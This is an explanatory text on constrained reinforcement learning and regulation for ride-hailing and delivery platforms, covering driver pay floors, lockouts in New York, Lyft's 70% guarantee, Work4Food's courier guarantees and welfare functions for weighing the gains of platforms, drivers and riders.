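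Limits for groups are a compromise. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), for example, studies a seller that must keep the difference between two groups' prices within a set amount. To apply limits like this, the platform needs to know who belongs to which group and have enough data on each. The limits don't protect people outside the listed groups, or people who do badly within a group that does well on average.

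The 50p rule in the table limits expected shortfall, the average amount by which pay falls below a target. An hour at £14 counts as £3 short and an hour at £20 counts as zero, so good hours cannot offset bad ones. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) shows that the decision problem remains a linear program under limits of this type. Designers can also guard against errors in their model of the city. *A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (2022) requires service to be fair across the city in the worst case within a range of possible conditions. The wider the range, the more income the platform gives up to prepare for conditions that may never occur.

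The strictest option applies the limit at every step, for example with a log barrier, which adds a term such as log(pay − 17) to the objective. As pay falls toward £17, the term falls toward minus infinity, so the algorithm keeps pay above the limit. It often keeps pay higher than it needs to, which costs the platform more than the limit itself would.

### Drivers as the training ground

A platform that learns in a live market can break its limits while it is learning. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call part of the problem "error cancellations". The usual guarantees add up violations over training, counting a round that more than meets the limit as a negative violation. In the small town, where the limit is £17, 100 rounds that alternate between £14 and £20 have a total violation of zero, even though drivers were £3 short in 50 of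 them.

Müller and colleagues count only the shortfalls, which gives £150. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls the two measures soft and hard violation, and notes that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when soft violation is zero.

Müller and colleagues, and later Lu and colleagues, reduce the swings by adding a small reward for randomness in the policy and shrinking the multiplier slightly in every round. With these changes, the small town's algorithm could approach a single policy that chooses between A and B at random, instead of jumping from one to the other. Müller and colleagues prove that their method's hard violation per round falls toward zero as learning continues, though only for problems small enough to list every state.

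Lu and colleagues prove a faster rate for the final policy. Their bound implies that making that policy ten times more accurate could take about 3,000 times as many updates. A more cumbersome method, which nearly solves the whole policy problem before each change to the multiplier, needs about 100 times as many. These are worst cases, and actual training may be much quicker.

None of these results guarantees that drivers will earn £17 in every round of training. The 2026 paper on soft and hard violation says that its guarantees do not cover each episode. A platform could do most of its learning in a simulator, keep a tested policy as a fallback, or compensate drivers for shortfalls during experiments. Compensation would also give the platform a financial reason to keep the experiments short.

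### Impossible limits and misleading ones

Most of the theory assumes that some policy beats every limit with room to spare, as policy B does by £3. If the limit were £21, even policy B would leave drivers £1 short, and the multiplier would rise forever. The algorithm would eventually give up any amount of platform income for a tiny improvement in pay. Designers usually cap the multiplier, in which case the algorithm would settle on a policy that misses the limit.

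A limit can also become impossible to meet partway through a shift. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a state infeasible when a future violation is already unavoidable. Suppose a platform promises £204 for a 12-hour shift, an average of £17 an hour, and no driver can earn more than £20 an hour. A driver who has made £130 after ten hours can reach only £170. The promise is not formally broken until the shift ends, but the algorithm would have had to act hours earlier to keep it.

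In practice, constraints can be difficult or impossible to meet. *Practical Constrained Optimization of Auction Mechanisms in E-Commerce Sponsored Search Advertising* (2018) sets limits by scaling current business figures up or down, and some combinations of these limits were impossible to satisfy. *A Primal-Dual Online Learning Approach for Dynamic Pricing* (2024) tests a pricing algorithm that must sell a minimum number of items. The algorithm's income approached the best achievable in all the settings tested, but its violations of the sales minimum depended on how hard that minimum was to meet.

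One response is to let the algorithm relax the limit but penalize it for doing so. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses a method that loosens each limit until the benefit of loosening it further equals a penalty chosen in advance. This makes impossible problems solvable, but it can also weaken a limit that the platform could have met. If the penalty in the small town were the square of the reduction in pounds, the algorithm would cut the limit by £1.67, to £15.33.

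A policy may fully satisfy a constraint that uses the wrong measure. In the UK trip records, hourly pay excluding standby time stayed well above £30, so a minimum set at that level would have held even as longer waits cut what drivers earned per logged-in hour.

Limiting a proxy can still protect people if the proxy has a known relationship to what they care about. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a toy cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the reward and the true goal, then derives an exact relationship by which a cap on one measured cost guarantees a minimum level of true performance. Driver pay has a similar relationship, because pay per logged-in hour equals pay per working hour times the share of logged-in time spent working. Minimums of £30 per working hour and 60% of logged-in time spent working would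 together guarantee £18 per logged-in hour, if both applied to each driver.

For riders, choosing a measure also means choosing an idea of fairness. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) cites a proof that four kinds of fairness, based on prices, demand, consumer surplus and the share of people who don't buy, cannot all hold at once. Suppose one group of riders would pay £26 for a trip and another £22. A £20 fare for everyone leaves them with surpluses of £6 and £2. To give both groups £6, the platform would have to charge the second group £16.

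### Limits learned from old records

To meet a constraint on drivers' pay, an algorithm has to predict what drivers would earn under a policy the platform may never have used. Predictions based on past records can be biased because the old policy did not assign work at random.

Suppose a platform has 100 experienced drivers and 100 new ones. It has been sending 80 of the experienced drivers to the airport, where they earn £20 an hour, and 20 of the new ones, who earn £12. The records show average airport pay of £18.40, so sending everyone there seems to meet a £17 minimum. But if each group's airport pay stayed the same, the average across all 200 drivers would be £16.

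Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, a paper from Lyft, correct for this by weighting each record by one over the probability of the action it describes. An experienced driver's record gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and a new driver's gets 1 / 0.2 = 5:

$$\frac{80 \times 1.25 \times 20 + 20 \times 5 \times 12}{80 \times 1.25 + 20 \times 5} = 16$$

The correction works only if the records include everything that affected both the assignment and the result. If dispatchers had also favored drivers who knew the airport well, and nobody recorded that, some bias would remain. Every type of driver must also have had some chance of each assignment. Where that chance was tiny, a few records get enormous weights. Ramachandiran and colleagues cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bring back some of the bias. The correction also can't account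 for the longer queue that would form if everyone went to the airport.

### Coupons at Lyft

Ramachandiran and colleagues apply the full linear program to ride coupons. Each week, the system decides whether to offer a rider a coupon. It sorts riders into eight groups by how recently and how often they have traveled and how much they have spent. The reward combines business measures that Lyft does not specify, with a discount factor of 0.9 per week. The constraint is a cap on the share of coupons.

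The researchers estimated riders' responses from 52 weeks of records and evaluated the resulting policy on records from the next 16 weeks. At the same coupon rate, the estimated long-term value of riders was 19% higher than under Lyft's past policy and 8% higher than under one that accounted only for the current week. The paper reports no live test.

The optimized policy moves some coupons from Lyft's most loyal riders to new customers and to big spenders who have stopped traveling. A coupon nearly tripled the immediate reward from one lapsed group but barely changed it for the best customers. This pattern could hurt people who depend on the service and book without a discount.

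The paper's framework could prevent that with a minimum coupon rate for each group. The shadow price would then measure the long-term value lost to each minimum. But the case study reports only the coupon cap, which protects the company's budget, so it doesn't show how much long-term value Lyft would lose by treating loyal riders better. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (2026), which plans bonuses for meal-delivery riders, also starts from a budget set by the company and looks for the best way to spend it.

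### Cars for quiet areas in Shenzhen

*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025), a study of where to send empty cars, comes closer to protecting an excluded party. The reward favors keeping cars busy and placing them where demand is, while a constraint requires available cars to stay spread out across the city so that people in areas with little demand can also get one. A log barrier applies this constraint at every step.

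The simulation covered 18,000 cars in central Shenzhen between 4 pm and 10 pm and used taxi records from 2016. The required spread was a fraction of the maximum, which an even distribution of cars would achieve. Raising the requirement from zero to half the maximum reduced the share of cars in use by less than 5% in the best case. Performance dropped sharply only when the requirement was very high.

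That is a small loss, but the paper doesn't measure it in revenue. If the lost trips were longer and more expensive than average, revenue could fall by more than 5%. Demand in the city center was also fairly balanced to begin with. Never repositioning cars already worked reasonably well, and better than two conventional planning methods. A city with a busy center and remote suburbs might lose a larger share of trips under the same guarantee.

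The simulated cars always go where the platform sends them. Human drivers would spend fuel and unpaid time driving to quiet areas, and the constraint has no term for their pay. The method partly addresses this by fixing the odds of repositioning in advance, so that the burden does not systematically fall on the same drivers. The constraint helps riders in quiet areas, but without extra pay, drivers as a group would bear some of the cost.

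### Guaranteed work for couriers in India

*Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) sets a minimum for each courier's pay. Its system, Work4Food, promises couriers a minimum amount of paid work per logged-in hour. If there isn't enough work, the platform pays the difference as a handout. Work4Food assigns food orders with a matching algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, but it addresses the same problem of protecting workers while controlling the platform's costs.

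The guarantee changes which courier is cheapest to use. Suppose a courier has a guarantee of 60 minutes' work so far and has done 40. A 30-minute order costs the platform only 10 minutes' extra pay, because the platform would have owed the other 20 anyway. Giving the same order to a courier who has already passed the guarantee costs 30 minutes' pay. The algorithm therefore tends to assign orders to couriers who are behind, though delivery time also affects the choice.

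Nair and colleagues tested the system on records from three Indian cities. In the largest by order volume, which had about 13,400 couriers and 159,000 orders a day, they compared it with FoodMatch, an algorithm that minimizes delivery time and guarantees nothing:

| | FoodMatch | Work4Food with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's payments to couriers (FoodMatch = 100) | 100 | 106 |
| Average delivery time | 15.9 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
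| Income inequality (Gini score, where 0 is equal) | 0.63 | 0.11 |

The guarantee removed most of the inequality in couriers' hourly income, while payments rose by about 6% and deliveries took 46 seconds longer. The guarantee itself probably cost more than that 6%, because Work4Food also saves money in other ways. Without the guarantee, it was 20% cheaper than FoodMatch, although deliveries took 1 minute 45 seconds longer.

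The platform can spend less on the guarantee by offering it to fewer couriers. In one version, the algorithm predicts how much work each courier will get and won't let a courier log in if the guarantee looks unaffordable. This cut handouts by up to 70%. Admitted couriers kept their guarantee, but anyone turned away earned nothing. The outcome would still satisfy a constraint on active couriers' pay, unless the constraint also covered everyone who wanted to work.

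### Where the number comes from

The formulas take the limit *b* as given, and the studies set it in very different ways. Nair and colleagues tie it to the legal minimum wage, while Jusup and colleagues try a range of values. In *Driver Surge Pricing* (2019), which models how to pay drivers when fares and pay are separate, drivers must earn at least as much as they could elsewhere. Such a limit keeps drivers on the platform but gives them no surplus, and it would fall if their alternatives got worse.

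A shadow price can help in choosing a limit but doesn't settle the choice. Suppose the small town has ten drivers. Raising their average pay by £1 an hour gives them £10 in total and costs the platform £3.33, with the rest coming from higher fares or less wasted driving. Whether the platform should make that trade depends on how much the drivers' £10 matters compared with the platform's loss and any loss to riders, which people have to judge.

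In one advertising example, the affected parties set the limits themselves. *PRO-Bid* (2026) describes a system that bids for ads on a large shopping platform. Each advertiser sets a total budget and can also set a limit such as a maximum cost per click. In a seven-day live test, the system improved compliance with these limits by 6.18% over the existing reinforcement learning method. The advertisers are paying customers who can take their budgets elsewhere. In the ride-hailing and delivery studies above, companies or researchers chose the limits, rather than drivers, couriers or riders.

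## What pay floors and guarantees do in practice

Since 2019, New York City has required Uber and Lyft to pay drivers a minimum for each trip. In 2024, Lyft promised its American drivers at least 70% of what riders pay, after certain fees. Such policies can raise the pay they cover without protecting hourly earnings, which also depend on how long drivers wait for trips and whether the app lets them log in. In New York, the companies kept recruiting drivers and later locked some of them out of the apps.

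### A minimum of £18 a trip

Take the example market from the pricing section, where riders request 100 − 2*p* trips an hour at a fare of *p* pounds and drivers will serve 4*w* − 20 trips at pay of *w* pounds. Free to set both, the platform charged £35, paid £12.50 and ran 30 trips. Now suppose the city imposes a pay floor of £18 per trip. The platform has no reason to pay more than that, so it picks the fare that maximizes

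$$(p - 18)(100 - 2p)$$

This peaks at a fare of £34 and 32 trips. At £18, however, drivers would be willing to serve 52. Other floors give different results:

| Pay floor per trip | Fare | Trips run | Trips drivers would serve | Platform income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pay is £12.50) | £35 | 30 | 30 | £675 |
| £14 | £32 | 36 | 36 | £648 |
| £18 | £34 | 32 | 52 | £512 |
| £22 | £36 | 28 | 68 | £392 |

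The £18 floor lowers the fare because it makes an extra trip less expensive for the platform. Without a floor, the platform has to raise everyone's pay slightly to attract one more driver, so an extra trip costs it about £20. With the floor, an extra trip costs £18, and the platform runs a few more. Once the floor passes £20, fares rise above £35 and trips fall below 30. The £14 floor produces the most trips, and every willing driver gets one.

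At £18, drivers want 20 more trips an hour than they get. If the platform shares out the 32 trips at random among willing drivers, their combined surplus rises from £112.50 to £208. But total surplus falls from £1,012.50 to £976, because some trips go to drivers who need nearly £18 while others who would have accepted £6 wait unpaid.

### How new drivers dilute the gain

*Impact of Congestion Charge and Minimum Wage on TNCs* (2020), a study of San Francisco, writes drivers' average hourly pay as

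$$w = \frac{\lambda\, p_d}{N}$$

where λ is the number of trips per hour, *p_d* is the pay per trip and *N* is the number of drivers at work. A floor per trip fixes only *p_d*.

Suppose each driver in the example can serve one trip an hour and decides whether to log on based on average hourly earnings, including waiting time. About 39 drivers log on and share the £576 from the 32 trips, averaging £14.76 an hour each. Pay per trip has risen by 44%, but hourly pay has risen by only 18%. If an unlimited number of people were willing to drive for £12.50 an hour, 46 would log on and hourly pay would fall back to that level.

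*Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) describes something close to this second case after Uber raised its fares. Drivers immediately earned more per trip and per hour. They then worked longer hours, while the higher fares put some riders off, so drivers spent a smaller share of their time carrying passengers. Within about two months, hourly earnings were back to roughly their old level. Riders' waits got shorter, but probably not by enough to make up for the higher fares.

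An earlier version of the study, *Labor Market Equilibration*, suggests that the gain disappeared because drivers faced no limit on their hours and new ones could join easily. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and the finding suits a company that would rather not raise pay per trip, but the formula also predicts it when entry is open. The study covers fare increases that Uber chose, whereas a pay floor need not raise fares. Its lesson for a floor is that higher pay per trip draws more work from drivers, which spreads the money over more hours.

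### Lyft's 70% guarantee

Lyft guarantees drivers a minimum share of what riders pay rather than a minimum amount. At the end of each week, Lyft adds up what riders paid for a driver's trips and subtracts government fees, benefit fees and other mandatory charges that it passes on to outside parties. If the driver received less than 70% of the remainder, Lyft pays the difference.

Subtracting external fees makes a large difference to the driver's share. The driver in the Uber statement described earlier got 45% of the fares. If all the money that went to neither the driver nor Uber counted as external fees, the driver's share by Lyft's method would be 73%, enough to satisfy the guarantee.

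*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) examines what happened after Lyft introduced the guarantee in its major markets on February 6, 2024. The rest of the country followed three months later, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Lyft supplied data on about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighboring markets. The new policy covered drivers from the first time they ended a trip in Los Angeles, wherever they drove afterward. The researchers compared these drivers with similar drivers not yet covered and, in other models, with the same drivers a year earlier.

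Depending on the model, drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%. Their hourly earnings rose by 18% in the most conservative model and by over 70% in the least conservative. Drivers also earned more per trip, and Lyft's income per driver hour rose by at least 10.5%. Li and colleagues call this a "win-win-win" and suggest that such guarantees could replace minimum pay laws.

The study counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider, because Lyft's data did not show when drivers became available. Without standby time, the results can't show whether pay per logged-in hour rose, the figure most likely to fall when drivers work more.

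Weeks off may also have inflated the rise in hourly earnings. The data have an entry for every driver in every week. Drivers averaged 5.2 hours a week and spent 3.8 of them, or 73%, with passengers, yet the average "utilization" in the data is 34%. Most likely, drivers took no trips in about half of the weeks, and those weeks count as zeros for both utilization and hourly earnings. A driver who went from working every other week to working every week would then appear to double their hourly pay.

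The comparison between drivers has a related weakness. Drivers entered the treated group by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so they all worked in the week they entered, while some drivers in the comparison group may have taken that week off. This may partly explain why the estimated effects were largest at the start and then faded, which Li and colleagues attribute to novelty. The model least exposed to this problem follows 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers from one year to the next and gives the lowest estimates, including the 8.6%.

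Even a reliable increase would not be due to the guarantee alone. On the same day, Lyft began showing drivers what the rider had paid for each trip and how much Lyft had kept. Hours rose by 30.7% among drivers who had earned more than 70% in every earlier week, and so had little to gain from the guarantee, and by 41.7% among the rest. If the comparison is sound, most of the response came from the new information or reassurance about future weeks, rather than the top-up payments.

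Some of the extra hours may also have come from Uber. Early results suggest that drivers who used several apps responded more strongly, as they would if they were switching hours to Lyft. Any gain from switching would vanish if every platform offered the same guarantee, so the study is weak support for replacing a law that binds all platforms.

Riders' waits in Los Angeles fell by about 3% relative to the neighboring markets, and people there opened the app about 3% more often. But waits for the treated drivers' own riders rose by about 2%. These drivers also canceled slightly more often and moved toward busy areas, possibly because they could now see which trips paid well. Their move toward busy areas may have left quieter areas with fewer cars.

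### New York's formula

New York's rule sets a minimum in dollars and tries to cover the time between trips. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the current version. For each trip, the company must pay at least

$$\frac{\text{cost per mile}}{U_{\text{distance}}} \times \text{miles} \;+\; \frac{\text{rate per minute}}{U_{\text{time}}} \times \text{minutes}$$

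The cost per mile covers the car, fuel, insurance and other expenses, while the rate per minute is the driver's income. Each *U* is a utilization rate, meaning the share of all drivers' working time or distance spent with a passenger. Dividing by it pays drivers for the time and distance between trips. In the Commission's example, drivers are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, so *U* is 50%. If the mile and minute rates for a trip come to $20, the driver must then be paid $40.

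Until 2025, the formula used one time-based rate for both time and distance. Drivers often park while they wait, so they have a passenger for a larger share of their miles than of their minutes. The Commission therefore set separate rates of 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, using data from May 2023 to April 2024. It also raised the cost per mile to $0.85.

| | March 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
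|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum per mile | $1.414 | $1.241 | $1.283 |
| Minimum per minute | $0.605 | $0.659 | $0.681 |
| Trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes | $28.76 | $29.08 | $30.05 |
| Trip of 15 miles and 30 minutes | $39.36 | $38.39 | $39.68 |

The rates in the first two columns come from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, and those in the last from its *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). The new formula in August 2025 raised the minimum for the 7.5-mile trip by about 1% and lowered it for trips faster than about 19 miles an hour. The Commission described the change as a raise of about 5% on the 7.5-mile trip, but that figure compares August with 2024 and comes mostly from the March inflation adjustment.

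Trips that leave the city have a separate rate for the miles outside it. *Further Amendment of Rules Relating to Minimum Pay* (2025) reduced that rate from $1.758 to $1.700 per mile. The new rate is exactly twice the basic cost per mile, presumably because drivers often return without a passenger.

The cost per mile is an average based on a driver survey and public data on vehicles and fuel. It started at $0.871. Uber and Lyft objected that the calculation treated old cars as almost worthless, so the Commission estimated the cars' trade-in values and lowered the figure to $0.85. A driver who owns a gasoline car spends about $0.75 a mile, while one who rents an electric car spends about $1.13. At the $0.85 rate, the renter has to cover the remaining 28 cents a mile out of the pay for their time.

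### Why the platforms locked drivers out

The utilization rate was supposed to make the platforms pay for idle drivers. If they recruited too many, drivers would spend less time with passengers, *U* would fall and every trip would cost more. The platforms kept adding drivers anyway, and shared rides fell by about 95%. The economists who assessed the original proposal had expected the platforms to limit recruitment or promote shared rides.

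The platforms also raised the rate through lockouts. In 2019 and again in 2024, they stopped some drivers from logging in or logged them off partway through a shift. A locked-out driver adds nothing to logged-in time, so the remaining drivers look busier. Lockouts let the companies avoid paying for downtime, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*.

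A threshold in the old rule made lockouts especially valuable to the platforms. The formula for each year used a utilization rate of 58% if the industry's actual rate in the previous calendar year was at least 53%, and used the actual rate otherwise. A fall from 53% to 52.9% would have raised every minimum by almost 10%, or about $2.77 on the 7.5-mile trip at the March 2025 rates. The rate was 53.3% in the last full year without lockouts, so a small further drop would have triggered this increase, and the platforms could prevent it by turning drivers away.

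The old rule also underpaid drivers because it assumed a rate of 58% when the actual rate was 53.3%. As a result, the per-minute payments covered only about 92% of the time the formula was meant to pay for.

The 2025 rules fix the two rates and end the automatic recalculation, so a lockout no longer lowers the minimum directly. They also require a company to give a driver 72 hours' notice before blocking access on a given day. Once a company lets a driver log in, it must allow access for 16 hours, with exceptions for reasons such as missing licenses, misconduct and refusing too many trips. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) reports that the city has 81,000 app drivers.

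These rules make lockouts more predictable without banning them. The Commission says it does not require companies to give drivers access, so a platform could still lock out the same driver every Tuesday if it gave three days' notice.

Fixed rates also leave drivers exposed if they spend less of their time with passengers. At the 2026 minimum, drivers who have a passenger 53.3% of the time get about $21.78 per logged-in hour for their time, plus mileage payments. If that share fell to 48%, they would get $19.61, and the platforms would pay no more per trip. Under the old rule, such a fall would have raised the minimum the following year. Now the city has to notice it and go through a full rulemaking. The 2025 changes took about seven months from publication to the first higher payments.

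Lyft argued that higher minimums would raise fares, reduce demand and leave drivers worse off overall. The Commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years and had not seen sufficient evidence for them. It did not publish an estimate of what fares, trips or hourly earnings would have been without the rule, so neither position has been tested properly.

### A minimum wage in a simulated Amsterdam

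A simulation can compare the same rule with and without lockouts. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) models two competing platforms in Amsterdam with 2,000 potential riders and 200 potential drivers. Each day, drivers choose between the platforms and another job that pays €12 an hour. If a driver earns less than the legal minimum per hour, the platform makes up the difference. The platforms take turns changing their fares, each testing three options and picking the most profitable. They optimize their income, but without reinforcement learning.

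In the lockout versions, each platform admits only one driver for every ten riders and favors those who have worked most regularly.

| | No minimum | €12, open access | €12, lockout | €14.40, open access | €14.40, lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers at work | 85 | 166 | 65 | 175 | 65 |
| Driver income per hour | €12.50 | €12.20 | €14.20 | €14.20 | €15.30 |
| Riders | 866 | 1,322 | 630 | 819 | 630 |
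| Average wait, minutes | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Platform's daily profit | €222 | −€620 | −€29 | −€2,400 | −€172 |

With open access, the €12 minimum nearly doubled the number of drivers without raising their average income. Riders gained the most, because fares fell from €1.40 to €1.20 per kilometer and waits got shorter. At €14.40 with open access, average income was slightly below the legal minimum, which the paper doesn't explain. With lockouts, the drivers who kept their access earned more, but about 100 others lost theirs and the number of riders fell by half. A minimum of €9.60, well below what drivers could earn elsewhere, made no difference to their income with or without lockouts.

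The losses are weak evidence about whether real platforms would survive. Ghasemi and colleagues fix the commission at 20% and each platform's other costs at €500 a day, so the platforms can't respond by taking a larger share. They also assume the size of the lockout instead of letting the platforms choose it. Every driver who loses access can fall back on a job at €12 an hour, only 50 cents less than driving paid without a minimum. A real driver with a car loan and no other job offer would lose far more.

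### Fining an operator that learns

*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studies a system closer to the ones this reference covers. The operator uses reinforcement learning to set prices and move empty cars around southern Manhattan, and its reward is profit minus any fines. The 850 cars are driverless, so the study concerns fares and service rather than pay. The same problem arises, though, because the operator can respond to a fine in ways the regulator did not intend.

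The first rule fines the operator for prices more than 20% above historical fares. The highest fine cut the share of travelers offered such prices from 22% to 1%. Over the six simulated hours, the operator paid only $28 in fines, but its profit fell by about $3,000, or 2.3%. Travelers gained about $6,700 after accounting for waiting.

Most of the benefit came in the afternoon, when cars were plentiful and high prices had simply taken money from riders. In the evening, 97% of the fleet was already busy. High prices had kept some people out of the queue, and without those prices, waits grew and more riders gave up. Lost requests more than doubled, from 309 to 667. The average wait rose by only about seven seconds, but that average includes the quiet afternoon. Some evening riders were worse off, often in places where service was already poor.

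Part of the response may be a side effect of training. Prices also fell where they had never been excessive, and at the two lower fines, the operator would have earned slightly more by keeping the policy it had learned without regulation and paying the fines. Kügler and colleagues suspect that heavy fines early in training, while the algorithm was still trying out prices, made it too cautious. A company with a better-trained algorithm might give up less.

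The second rule fines the operator when it serves less than 60% of travelers in any district. The researchers calculated this share from everyone who wanted to travel, including those who chose public transport. If they had counted only people who requested a car, the operator could have met the target by raising prices until few people asked. Service fell short in 26% of district and time combinations without fines, and in 16% with the strongest fines. The remaining shortfalls were mostly in the evening, when there were no spare cars to send.

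A second algorithm was trained to act as the regulator and adjust the fines every hour in each district. It learned to lower them in the evening, when they could achieve little. This improved the regulator's score by up to 15.6% over a fixed fine equal to the average. With 1,250 cars instead of 850, the shortfall dropped to 9% of cases.

### What a floor should measure

The example market shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose again that a driver can serve one trip an hour and decides whether to log on by average hourly earnings:

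| Rule | Fare | Trips | Drivers logged in | Pay per logged-in hour | Platform income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | £35 | 30 | 30 | £12.50 | £675 |
| £18 per trip | £34 | 32 | 39 | £14.76 | £512 |
| 70% of the fare | £25 | 50 | 50 | £17.50 | £375 |
| £18 per logged-in hour, open access | £25 | 50 | 52 | £18.00 | £314 |
| £18 per logged-in hour, lockouts allowed | £34 | 32 | 32 | £18.00 | £512 |

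The fourth rule changes the platform's incentives most. The platform has to pay all 52 drivers whether or not they have a trip, so it cuts the fare to £25 to keep them busy. If it is allowed to lock drivers out, it admits only 32, raises the fare back to £34 and earns £198 more. The drivers it admits get their £18 either way, so a regulator who looked only at their pay would see no difference.

The 70% rule also does well here, because the platform can earn more only by increasing total fares. It would do worse in a quiet market, since it guarantees nothing when there are few fares to share. How well it works also depends on what counts as the fare, as the 45% statement shows.

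An hourly pay guarantee can exclude most of the time drivers spend waiting. Ghasemi and colleagues note that California promised drivers 120% of the local minimum wage under Proposition 22, yet their net income stayed well below the state minimum. The guarantee covers only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider, so a driver who spends 60% of logged-in time on such work is guaranteed 72% of the minimum wage per logged-in hour.

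Pay per logged-in hour, after expenses, is therefore the best measure of what a floor achieves, but it is harder to use as the legal basis for payment. A driver could log in to two apps and collect twice for the same wait, or stay logged in and refuse every trip. New York's formula avoids this by paying for waiting time only through completed trips, but as a result it protects only the average driver. A driver who has passengers 40% of the time gets the same rate per trip as one who has them 65% of the time.

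Whichever measure a city uses, it also needs to count the people who wanted to work and could not. New York has begun to collect this information. Under the 2025 rules, companies must report when and why a driver became unavailable or was kept from logging in. One of the listed reasons is "supply management".

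## Objectives that combine several parties' welfare

A pay floor limits how a platform can pursue income. Another remedy is to change the algorithm's objective so that drivers' and riders' gains directly raise its reward. Researchers have designed such dispatch systems since at least 2019, and in simulation some spread income more evenly among drivers with little or no loss in total earnings. But these systems take the money available to drivers as given, so they don't prevent a platform from keeping more of each fare.

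### A reward with one entry per party

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single reward with a vector, with one number for each affected party. For the earlier trip with a £20 fare and £14 pay, the reward would be (6, 3, 6), the surplus in pounds of the platform, the driver and the rider. The value function also becomes a vector, with a separate estimate of each party's expected future reward.

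Vectors of several parties' welfare can't always be ranked. Suppose a platform has four policies, which give the platform, drivers and riders welfare of (10, 2, 4), (6, 4, 5), (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) and (5, 3, 4). All three parties are better off under the second policy than under the fourth, so the second dominates the fourth. No policy dominates any of the first three, because switching from one of them to any other policy makes at least one party worse off, so these three make up the Pareto frontier.

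A real system can have far too many such policies to list, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020, *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*). Designers therefore usually pick a welfare function, which turns each vector into one number, and look for the policy that scores highest.

### Four ways to score an outcome

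The simplest welfare function adds up the entries. The Nash product multiplies them, and the worst-off rule looks only at the smallest. Each one favors a different policy:

| Platform, drivers, riders | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 4) | **16** | 80 | 2 |
| (6, 4, 5) | 15 | **120** | 4 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) | 13.5 | 91 | **4.5** |

The change in the Nash product depends on the percentage change in each party's gain. Moving from the first policy to the second reduces the platform's gain by 40%, doubles the drivers' gain, and raises the riders' gain by 25%, so the product rises by 50%.

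All three belong to one family, the generalized means:

$$W_p(v) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *v* is the vector of gains and *n* is the number of parties. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the average gain, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the *n*th root of the Nash product, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the smallest gain. In the example, (10, 2, 4) scores highest when *p* is above about 0.66, (6, 4, 5) when *p* is between about −7.5 and 0.66, and (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) when *p* is lower.

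Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that the best policy can depend heavily on *p*, and the people affected may not agree on its value. They propose computing a small portfolio of policies, so that at least one is close to the best for any *p* up to 1. Here a single policy might be enough, since (6, 4, 5) reaches 94% of the best score at *p* = 1 and 89% under the worst-off rule.

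The generalized Gini function, which Siddique and colleagues use, sorts the gains from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight:

$$G_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three policies score 4.2, 4.7 and 4.5, so (6, 4, 5) scores highest. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, equal shares score highest instead. The function approaches the average as the weights become equal, and the worst-off rule as the first weight approaches 1.

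Unlike the sum, the Gini function and the Nash product also satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, which requires welfare to rise when one party transfers some of its gain to a worse-off party without reversing their positions. When the platform raised the £20 fare to £24 and cut pay from £14 to £12, total surplus stayed at £15, but the Nash product would have fallen from 108 to 24. To maximize that product, the platform would charge £21 and pay £16, leaving each party with a gain of £5.

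### Units and starting points

The choice of welfare function is only part of the decision, because the result can also depend on how the designer measures each party's gains. Suppose the designer measures drivers' gains in units a tenth as large, so that every driver entry is ten times higher. Or suppose the designer counts drivers' whole pay instead of the part above their reservation pay, which adds 10 to every driver entry. Neither change affects anyone's actual gains, but both can change the favored policy:

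| Welfare function | Original numbers | Drivers' entry × 10 | Drivers' entry + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 2, 4) | (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) | (10, 2, 4) |
| Nash product | (6, 4, 5) | (6, 4, 5) | (10, 2, 4) |
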